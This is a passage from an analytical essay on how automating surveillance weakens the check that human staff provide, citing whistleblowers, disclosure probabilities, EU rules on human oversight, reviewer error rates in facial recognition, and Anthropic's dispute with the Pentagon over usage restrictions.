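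These studies record real behaviour on a large scale, which is a great advantage over questionnaires, but they cannot show whether automation itself deterred people. The agency used machines to collect data and analysts to read some of it, and the public learned about both at once. After *Dobbs*, people also had new criminal laws to fear. Until recently, there was little research even on chilling effects in general. The Berkman Klein Center's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2021) quotes Penney on a "clear dearth" of systematic theory and evidence.

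Penney identifies four factors that make a chilling effect stronger, which are observation, uncertainty, personal threats and the watcher's power. According to Chen, Penney concludes that personal threats have the greatest effect. Automation is not one of the four factors, but it can change each of them, and it doesn't always make the chilling effect stronger. Software that reads every message increases observation, and people who don't know what it looks for become more uncertain. But a speed camera with a published tolerance leaves a driver less uncertain than an officer who may decide not to write a ticket. People may also feel less inhibited if they think no person is involved. Raveendhran and Fast cite an earlier experiment in which people revealed more sensitive information to a virtual interviewer when they believed it was automated.

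The July 2026 Schneier on Security essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* uses Penney's theory to argue that AI will slow social progress. It says most people first saw same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana as immoral and illegal, then as moral but still illegal, and finally as moral and legal. During the middle stage, some people had to break the law and show everyone else that it did little harm. The essay argues that nobody will be able to run such experiments if AI can detect and punish nearly every offence.

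The argument is plausible. Bambauer warned that better detection would make bad laws harsher, and this argument adds that the laws might also last longer. But the evidence consists of two changes that succeeded. Both continued while phones and the internet were making surveillance much cheaper, and the internet also helped people with unpopular habits find one another. A defender of the essay could reply that AI surveillance has no real precedent. That may be right, but it also means that history cannot confirm the essay's prediction. A society that had stifled such a change would have trouble noticing, since nobody would know what people might have tried.

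### The machine or the watching

To separate the effect of automation from the effect of surveillance, a study needs to compare people who are unwatched, watched by people and watched by machines. Raveendhran and Fast came closest in their fourth experiment, in which 1,063 adults imagined working at a consulting firm. Without monitoring, 82 per cent said they liked the situation. The figure was 47 per cent with tracking by software alone, and 40 or 41 per cent with tracking by a person, depending on whether that person was a stranger or a colleague. Software tracking therefore lowered the figure by 35 percentage points, and having a human watcher instead lowered it by another six or seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

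Studies of workplace monitoring also suggest that being monitored matters in itself. In a 2022 analysis described in Scientific American, the management researcher Daniel Ravid combined studies of more than 23,000 people. He found no link between monitoring and performance, but monitored workers tended to be more stressed. Another study found that truck drivers with electronic monitors were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash.

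The experiments that compare humans with machines hold the amount of watching constant so that researchers can tell whether the type of watcher caused the result. In Schlund and Zitek's experiment, the algorithm and the human both analysed a sample of calls, and in Nikolova's, human supervisors monitored the factory as constantly as the AI did. Outside the laboratory, employers usually buy monitoring software to watch more. The experiments can therefore show how people react to a different watcher, but not to the extra watching that automation makes affordable.

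These studies also capture first impressions. Raveendhran and Fast note that as people get used to being tracked, they may stop noticing who is tracking them. Schlund and Zitek ran their studies before chatbots such as ChatGPT were publicly available, and their explanation depends on people believing that software cannot understand context. Someone who has since discussed her divorce with a chatbot may no longer believe that, and may worry less that a machine will misread her and more that it will understand her too well.

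### When acceptance is a bad guide

Even a perfect measure of people's reactions would not show whether surveillance respects their rights or who gains power from it. A worker may happily wear a tracking badge because software doesn't make her feel judged. Her employer then has a record of every conversation she has at work and can search it if she joins a union. She has less power than before, even if she tells a researcher that she feels more autonomous. On the domination account of privacy, her comfort makes things worse because it removes a reason for her to object. Raveendhran and Fast see this danger and urge people to consider the long-term consequences before accepting intensive tracking.

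They also advise employers to consider fully automating tracking, so that workers worry less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek similarly suggest presenting algorithmic monitoring as help with development, though they warn of a backlash if an employer then uses it for evaluation. Both suggestions could make work more pleasant, but they could also help an employer overcome justified resistance, and neither would give workers any say over what the employer collects.

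People's dislike of machine surveillance is not a reliable sign that it is unfair, either. A white driver in Florida might prefer a police officer to a speed camera because officers gave white drivers discounts on speeding tickets more often. That preference would be sincere and reasonable for that driver, but it would not make the officers' choices fair.

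## How often surveillance staff refuse or speak out

People can object to surveillance only if they know about it, and they have sometimes learned of it from someone who worked on it. One argument that staff restrain their superiors is that managers avoid giving orders they expect to cause trouble, but nobody can count orders that were never given. The cases of staff who did refuse or speak out show what such people can achieve and how rare they are.

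### A technician and a contractor

In mid-2003 the American phone company AT&T moved Mark Klein, a technician, to a building in San Francisco where its network joined the rest of the internet. He had to connect cables to "splitters", which sent one copy of the traffic to its destination and another into Room 641A. Only workers with clearance from the National Security Agency (NSA) could enter that room.

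In January 2006, the newly retired Klein went to EFF and offered its lawyers AT&T's wiring diagrams. Cindy Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’* that several people had already hinted to the group about such spying, but none would go on the record or supply documents.

AT&T threatened to sue Klein but never did, according to EFF, which used his evidence in lawsuits against AT&T and the NSA. Neither suit stopped the spying. EFF recounts that Congress gave the phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008. In 2019 a federal judge ruled for the NSA in an order reproduced in EFF's *Jewel excerpts of record vol. 1* (2019). Klein had never worked inside the room, so the judge found that he could "only speculate" about what data the equipment processed and why. In *Carolyn Jewel v. NSA* (2021), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision, finding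 that the customers had too little evidence of their standing to sue.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, could see what the agency did with its data. He concluded that it had gone from watching particular terrorists to watching everyone in case they became terrorists. In 2013 he copied secret files, fled the country and gave the files to journalists. The government charged him under the Espionage Act and cancelled his passport, and he has lived in Russia ever since, according to Connecticut Public's *A decade on, Edward Snowden remains in Russia* (2023).

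He had reason to distrust official channels. William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, had complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002 about waste and mismanagement. FBI agents raided Binney's home five years later, though prosecutors never charged him.

Snowden's disclosures changed more than Klein's did. Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and an appeals court later ruled that the programme had been unlawful (Setzer, 2020, *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*). Encryption also became much more common. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, said that Snowden had caused irreversible damage to the country and its allies. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, thinks Snowden did more good than harm but accepts that the leak must have caused some loss of intelligence.

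Much of the surveillance Snowden exposed has continued. Section 702, the law behind many of the programmes, lets the NSA collect Americans' communications with people abroad without a warrant. Congress renewed and expanded it in 2024, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *11 years after Snowden revelations government still expanding surveillance* (2024). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that Section 702 expired in June 2026, but that existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027 and senior Democrats are trying to renew the law before then.

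### Refusing to take part

In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, announced that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. In their letter, reprinted in the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014), they objected that the unit spied on people whether or not those people were involved in violence. In *Intel troops*, one signatory, an Arabic translator called N., told Levy that soldiers were ordered to note "juicy" details such as debts, illnesses and sexual orientation, which Israeli intelligence could use to pressure people into becoming informers.

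Many people sympathised with the letter but would not sign it. A friend of N.'s agreed with it completely but feared that signing would damage a planned career. Some signatories had already been quietly refusing reserve duty by inventing exams or trips abroad, so their commanders did not know they objected.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF dismisses unit 8200 reservists who refused to serve in Palestinian territories* reports that the army dismissed all 43 reservists in January 2015, but Zitun's *IDF dismisses several intel reservists over refusenik letter* reports that it dismissed only some. The army accused them of exploiting their military service to express a political opinion. The reservists replied that the unit's operations had made military service political, according to +972 Magazine's *IDF commander dismisses Unit 8200 refuseniks*. Their letter started a public argument, but the unit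 kept watching Palestinians, later on a much larger scale.

A single lieutenant in the same unit had more effect in 2003. After a bombing in Tel Aviv killed 23 people, the army planned an air strike on a building in Gaza that belonged to the Palestinian party Fatah. According to Levy's intelligence sources, the unit had to find out when people were inside, whoever they were, so that the strike could go ahead. The lieutenant refused to pass on the information, and the army called off the strike. It then put him on trial and moved him from his post to administrative work. Instructors later used an inaccurate account of the case to teach recruits that no order in Unit 8200 could be manifestly unlawful.

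He succeeded because the strike depended on information he controlled. If software had counted the phones in the building and reported directly to the air force, his refusal would have changed nothing. The 43 reservists lacked that advantage because the unit could give their work to others.

Staff may also stop an institution by failing to act at a decisive moment. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces waiting for them did not attack. A month later Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin crossing, faced a growing crowd that had heard the border was open. He rang his superiors repeatedly, got no workable instructions and finally opened the gate. East Germany, which might have punished him, ceased to exist within a year.

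If the gate had opened only on a signal from the ministry, it would have stayed shut that night. But the leadership was already hesitating, and in Leipzig the officers' reluctance is hard to separate from the lack of a clear order to attack, so neither event shows that officers will resist a confident government.

### A censor who let posts through

In *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu (2026) describes Liu Lipeng, who joined the Chinese social media platform Weibo in 2011 as one of 120 censors. Software blocked the most sensitive phrases automatically and sent milder ones to the censors. Each censor processed an average of 3,000 posts an hour. Most of his colleagues did not use Weibo and did not care what they deleted.

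That July two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and the censors received orders to suppress questions about the cause. Liu Lipeng grew uneasy and sometimes let forbidden posts through. Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up* reports that by the time he left, he was approving everything he reviewed. If the 120 censors shared the work equally, he could have let through at most about one flagged post in 120.

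Liu Lipeng achieved more by keeping records. In 2016 he gave the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, several hundred pages of logs containing Weibo's internal instructions from most of 2011 to 2014. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes managers telling censors to make posts "invisible", so that only the author could still see them, and not to be stricter than a rival platform. Three Weibo employees later confirmed to Radio Free Asia that the logs were genuine. Researchers learned a great deal from them, but the censorship continued. Liu moved to the United States in 2020 because he feared retaliation.

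Moderators at Western platforms who go public have more often described their own working conditions, as Daniel Motaung did after working for a Facebook contractor in Nairobi. Facebook's best-known whistleblower, Frances Haugen, was a product manager who in 2021 disclosed thousands of pages of research on harms the company knew about. Like Liu Lipeng, she could show people company documents, which are much harder to deny than a moderator's memories.

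### Microsoft and Unit 8200

According to Reuters (2025), the Guardian and other outlets reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agency was Unit 8200, whose unofficial mantra was "a million calls an hour", according to Calcalist. No staff could have listened to that many calls, so each member would have known only a small part of what the unit collected.

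Microsoft employees had been protesting for months about the company's work for the Israeli military. One of them, Ibtihal Aboussad, interrupted its fiftieth anniversary event. Microsoft later dismissed her and another protester, Vaniya Agrawal, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cuts cloud services to Israeli Defence Ministry unit following surveillance review*. At the time, the company said it had no evidence that its technology had harmed civilians in Gaza.

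After the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the services. His memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explains that the investigators had not opened the Israeli defence ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised to keep them private. They relied on the company's financial statements, internal documents and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith also credited the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft, who had information the company could not access.

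The protests probably made the issue harder for managers to ignore, and Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about it. But the timing suggests that the published evidence was decisive. The protesters could threaten the company's reputation but could not prove what was in the files. Even then, Microsoft continued other work for Israel, and its decision did not stop the unit from storing recordings elsewhere.

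### Long obedience and private abuse

Far more surveillance staff kept quiet than spoke out. The Stasi operated for almost forty years with the cooperation of tens of thousands of officers. Fear explains some of this silence. In 1981, East Germany executed Werner Teske, a Stasi captain, for planning to defect with secret documents.

FBI agents faced no such threat. From 1956 to 1971 the bureau ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to spy on and disrupt political groups, including the civil rights movement. Agents forged letters and spread rumours, and in 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself. Many agents could have exposed the programme, but it ended only after outside activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent its files to newspapers.

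Staff may also use surveillance for their own purposes. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about twelve confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003, many of them involving employees' partners. On his first day with access, one man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. In Kansas, a police chief used Flock's number plate readers to check on his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times.

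Such abuse can become normal in a whole unit. Levy's interviewees described colleagues who passed around Palestinians' private photographs and told one another when to listen in for sex chats. In one department, soldiers turned out the lights and played a recording of a sex chat at full volume to several dozen people. The commanders knew about this, and when one soldier told friends it was wrong, the answer was that it hurt nobody.

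Replacing these soldiers with software would spare Palestinians that humiliation. It would also remove the people who later told a newspaper about it.

### The odds of disclosure

The chance that a secret gets out depends on how many people know it and how willing each is to reveal it. If each of *n* people independently discloses it with probability *p* in a year, the chance that they all stay silent that year is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

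Suppose that *p* is 0.1 per cent, ten times the invented rate used earlier to illustrate the staff view. A programme with 1,000 people then has a 63 per cent chance of exposure each year, while one with 20 people has a 2 per cent chance.

The real value of *p* may be far lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed: the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The NSA case, with 30,000 employees and six years of secrecy, gave the lowest estimate, about 4 disclosures per million people a year. The FBI case, with 500 people and also six years of secrecy, gave the highest, about 245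 per million.

The table shows the chance of at least one disclosure in a year at each rate.

| People who know | Invented rate (1,000 per million) | Grimes's highest rate (245 per million) | Grimes's lowest rate (4.09 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.008% |

At the lowest rate, even 1,000 people are a weak check. But Grimes deliberately made that rate low by counting every NSA employee, although he thought far fewer knew about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the same method gives a rate of about 123 per million, thirty times as high. The case helps to estimate how likely the whole group was to leak, but not how many people shared the secret. That number matters for automation because replacing 29,000 employees who never knew about a programme would not help keep it hidden.

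Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that come to light, pushes the estimate upwards instead. All three secrets Grimes studied came out, and nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. If the NSA had run ten similar programmes and only one had leaked within six years, his method would give a rate about a seventh as high. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may inflate his figures, but he thinks his cautious assumptions about headcount more than make up for it.

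The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. The Unit 8200 signatories spent about a year sounding out friends, so their letter was closer to one decision than to 43. Suppose 1,000 employees work in ten offices of 100, and everyone in an office either speaks out or stays silent together. If each office has a 0.1 per cent chance of speaking out in a year, the yearly chance of disclosure is 1 per cent instead of 63. Influence can also make disclosure more likely, if one person's courage makes a colleague more willing to speak. The army's treatment of the 2003 lieutenant probably discouraged others. One signatory said that at least one person had refused in 2003, but that there had been nobody like him in 2014.

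The NSA had twelve confirmed cases of abuse in about ten years, or slightly more than one a year, while Grimes's estimate implies about a one-in-eight chance of a major leak each year. By this rough comparison, known abuse was about ten times as common as major leaks, and some abuse surely went undetected. The agency's staff did not necessarily do more harm than good, because one disclosure can end a programme that affects millions, while a man who reads his former girlfriend's email harms a few people.

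Automation complicates this by shrinking the group over time. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's formula gives wrong results when the number of people changes. Grimes replied that his main results assumed a constant number, and that the formula understated the risk of exposure for shrinking groups.

Multiplying the yearly chances of silence together avoids the problem. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent, a programme with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance of exposure over ten years. If it starts with 1,000 people and drops to 20 after two years, the chance is 88 per cent. Even that is too low if the 980 who leave can still talk. Klein had retired when he went to EFF, and Liu Lipeng leaked his logs after leaving Weibo. Automating an old programme therefore leaves many former staff who know about it, a group that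 would not exist if the programme had been automated from the start.

### Who would still know

Once the analysts have gone, the remaining engineers, administrators and contractors may not know what the analysts knew. Klein understood the wiring but not what the NSA did with the traffic. Microsoft could measure how much storage its customer used but had promised not to look at what was stored. N. had never seen the whole system, but soldiers had to write down people's illnesses and debts, so N. knew that the system turned these into leverage.

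The administrators who choose the targets know the purpose best but are also the most likely to have agreed to it. A disclosure may therefore depend on an engineer who happens to look at the instructions as well as the code. Colleen Taylor, who warned her department about Robodebt, recognised the false debts because she knew how officers had calculated real ones. An engineer who had never handled a case might see only that the program was running as designed.

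Automation could give such an engineer better evidence than a clerk's memory. The judge in the NSA case excluded the documents Klein had supplied, partly because their dates suggested that they were not made at the time of the events they described. Automatic records of each instruction, search and alert would be less open to that objection. They could also show a pattern across thousands of cases that no single auditor could prove, such as the excess of journalists in Barak's imaginary tax audits.

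But the institution decides what the system records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. It can also log every time an employee opens them. If 20 people still had access, managers could soon work out who had copied the file.

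## Whether a human in the loop preserves the check

Lawmakers who want to automate surveillance but keep human judgment usually require a human in the loop. The engineers who remain after automation replaces the analysts may not know what a system is for, but a reviewer sees its alerts every day and can, at least formally, refuse to act on them.

A reviewer can catch errors, such as a match with the wrong person, and can also restrain power by refusing to help when the software works correctly but its use is wrong. Suppose a police chief puts a journalist on a watchlist because her reporting embarrassed him. A camera films her at a railway station, the software raises an alert, and an officer compares two photographs and correctly confirms the match. Other officers then stop the journalist. The reviewing officer has made no mistake, but to restrain the chief, he would have had to ask why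 she was on the list, which the photographs don't show.

### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this gives institutions a reason to add a person who clicks "approve" on everything. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be "meaningful", but Green found that none of the policies using that word defined it.

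Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing and employment. According to the text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

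For remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, the Act also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the ground that it is disproportionate, although a false match can do the most damage in these settings.

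None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for law enforcement and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

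Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about errors. The power to disregard an output "in any particular situation" comes closest to restraining an institution, because an overseer could use it without showing that the machine was wrong. But the article gives overseers no right to know why their institution is looking for someone, and no protection if they refuse to cooperate.

### How well reviewers catch errors

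Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. They follow wrong recommendations and overrule right ones. American judges often depart from risk scores, but many do so to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can lead people to trust its mistakes. Green mentions one exception, a county child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of the software's errors.

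Later evidence suggests that whether reviewers over-rely on automated advice depends a good deal on their job and expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected this automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that did not detect it tested specialists on tasks from their own field.

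*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain this, but the experiment cannot prove it, because cadets differ from other people in many ways. Overruling a machine can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their system's correct identification of it as civilian.

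In the experiment most relevant to surveillance, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Most were pairs of different people whom commercial facial recognition software would wrongly match. Volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of these false matches at the loosest of three security settings and 21 per cent at the strictest. A strict setting removes the easy mistakes, so the false matches that remain are between people who really do look alike. The share of false matches that volunteers accepted also varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

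Strict settings weaken human oversight, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, but they still protect more people. Suppose software compares ten million pairs of different people. A loose threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and a strict one that wrongly matches one in 100,000 produces 100. At roughly the volunteers' miss rates, reviewers would let through about 850 false matches with the loose threshold and 21 with the strict one. The threshold does far more than the reviewer to keep innocent people from being stopped.

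The same results give a rough idea of what the EU's two-person rule could achieve. If two reviewers each accept 21 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about 4 per cent. In practice the figure would be higher, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool another. The rule would also reject more genuine matches. The volunteers recognised only 67 per cent of these, so two of them working independently would both confirm about 45 per cent. Trained officers would probably do better, and the experiment used particularly difficult pairs. But its photographs were clearer than most street footage, and officers, unlike the volunteers, know the software's result, which may make them less likely to disagree with it.

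### London's alerts

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition in London and reported in 2019 that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility" of the system. According to Green, officers judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

The system now makes far fewer mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. These deployments produced about 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Police confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, or about one in 170, and listed roughly 50 others as true but unconfirmed.

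These figures are better evidence about the software than about the officers. Even if every unconfirmed alert was false, an officer who approved all the alerts without looking would have been correct about 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

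Officers' responses to false alerts are more useful evidence. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black, between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers arrested none of them but left only four alone. With the other six, officers presumably discovered the mistake through a conversation or an identity check, after the stop had begun.

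Ten cases are too few for a reliable measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to demanding experiments. A checklist might confirm that officers have a button for rejecting alerts. In an experiment, a police force could mix known false matches into the real alerts and count how many of the false matches its officers reject.

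London's officers have time to think. A typical deployment lasts about five hours and produces ten alerts, or one every half hour. They also use some discretion, since the record lists "no action" for more than a third of alerts. The record gives no reasons, so these could include people whom officers let go out of mercy, people who turned out to be obeying a court order, and people who disappeared into the crowd.

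But most of the watchlists held between 17,000 and 18,700 people, and an officer who reviews ten matches does not decide whether the other people belong on the list or whether to scan the crowd at all. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to one false match and no arrests. A reviewer who correctly rejected that match would not have prevented the police from scanning everyone else.

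### Armed officers and stolen cars

The person who reviews a number plate reader's alert may be an armed officer already on the way to the car. In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread Brandon Upchurch's plate and flagged his truck as stolen. Shahid recounts that officers reached him within minutes, set a police dog on him and arrested him. He was not convicted, but he lost his job and his home. In Arkansas, police held a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen, according to the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026).

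Anyone could have caught the Toledo error by comparing the plate on the truck with the plate in the alert, which is much easier than comparing two strangers' faces. Several humans were in the loop, but the alert had led them to expect a car thief.

### Review after the fact

Social media platforms often remove a post first and involve a person only if the user appeals. By the European Commission's count, they have reversed nearly 50 million decisions, or 30 per cent of those that users appealed, so these reviews correct many errors.

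Appeals to a human reviewer preserve the check only for users who know they can appeal and take the trouble. Green makes a similar objection to any right to human review after an automated decision, because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Review can also come too late to help, as when a platform removes a post about a Saturday demonstration and restores it the following Tuesday.

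Appeals also do little to restrain the platform, because the reviewer only decides whether a post broke the platform's rules. If those rules forbid criticism of the government, an accurate reviewer will uphold the removal of a critical post. Liu Lipeng, a censor at Weibo, restrained his employer a little by letting forbidden posts through, but an audit would have counted each one as an error.

### What a reviewer needs

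A reviewer needs information that is not in the alert. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer without payslips could easily have approved a false debt. Withholding the software's answer at first can also help. Green cites studies in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes this as the independence to challenge a system's output instead of deferring to it as if it were an infallible expert. Formal authority is not enough if reviewers are penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where managers measure how many cases people process, overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the system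 is known to be wrong.

Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice, which might prevent careless or prejudiced overrides. But it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

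The effect grows with the number of alerts. Suppose a reviewer must clear every alert within a seven-hour day, or 420 minutes. Approving an alert takes her one minute. Rejecting one takes ten, because she has to open the file, check the facts and write an explanation.

| Alerts a day | Average minutes per alert | Most alerts she can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | 42 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 24 |
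| 400 | 1.05 | 2 |

With 42 alerts, the reviewer could reject all of them if they were all wrong. With 400, she can reject only two and must approve the other 398, however many are false. In the earlier example of a government scanning a million people, about ten alerts in eleven were false. Her employer limited her ability to reject alerts by buying software that produces more of them, although she kept her authority and nobody told her to approve anything.

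The institution could hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for an alert, or let an alert lapse if nobody approves it in time. If alerts lapse, a shortage of reviewers leads to fewer penalties instead of more penalties that nobody has examined. But the institution might then miss real threats, so it has a reason to prefer quick approval.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who gives the final approval is the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the institution that chose it.

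Green's main example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the companies were responsible for its use, and no reviewer, including the detective, could change that.

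The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the detective had some control. A proper investigation would probably have cleared the man. But if a system is wrong 24 times out of 25, a department that relies on its detectives to catch every mistake should expect wrongful arrests. In Toledo, the federal judge who approved Upchurch's $35,000 settlement reportedly remarked that "Flock Flocked up," but the settlement was with the arresting officer.

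A reviewer who expects to be blamed for mistakes may check alerts more closely, but this helps only if she has the time and information to find the mistakes. The effect also depends on which mistakes she is blamed for. If her managers punish her for missing a wanted man but not for stopping an innocent one, she will protect herself by approving doubtful alerts.

### When approval only lends legitimacy

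Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer jobseekers. According to Green, the agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, it described the software as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. The agency could therefore defend the algorithm as accurate while using staff judgment to excuse its faults.

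Green argues that better reviewers would not solve this problem. Even a reviewer who caught every error could not prevent the harm of a system that works as intended but expands surveillance or violates people's rights, and catching the errors would make the system harder to oppose. He is right about the limits of catching errors, but any safeguard that works makes a system more acceptable, and sometimes it should, as when review reduces false arrests. Review becomes a cover when an institution uses it to answer a different objection, such as that the police should not be looking for these people at all.

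People may notice the difference, which could be why adding human supervisors to AI monitoring barely helped in Nikolova's survey.

Whether a reviewer restrains an institution depends on what happens after she says no. If the software then sends the alert to the next person in the queue, her refusal delays the institution by a minute. The Israeli lieutenant who stopped an air strike in 2003 was much harder to bypass. A reviewer has similar power only if her refusal ends the matter, or at least forces a superior to overrule her openly and give a reason.

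The officer who reviews a match must also know enough to object. A police force could test this by adding an improper entry to a watchlist, such as one listing a volunteer only for attending a lawful protest, and seeing whether any officer who confirmed the match questioned the reason for the listing. A force could fail this test even if its officers caught every false match.

Showing officers the reason for each entry would help, but the chief in the first example would write that the journalist was suspected of harassment, not that she had embarrassed him. As with Barak's imaginary tax audits, only someone who saw the whole list could notice that it contained too many journalists.

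## What could replace the check that staff provide

If reviewers see too little to object to an improper watchlist, someone else has to object. Surveillance staff could refuse an order, show mercy to one person or disclose what they knew. Having to pay them also kept surveillance scarce. No substitute does all of this, and each depends on someone whom a determined government or employer can pressure, replace or bypass.

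### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that supply the software are now in the best position to refuse. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

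That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

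The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning his under secretary Emil Michael, who had just called Anthropic "hostile" in a memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

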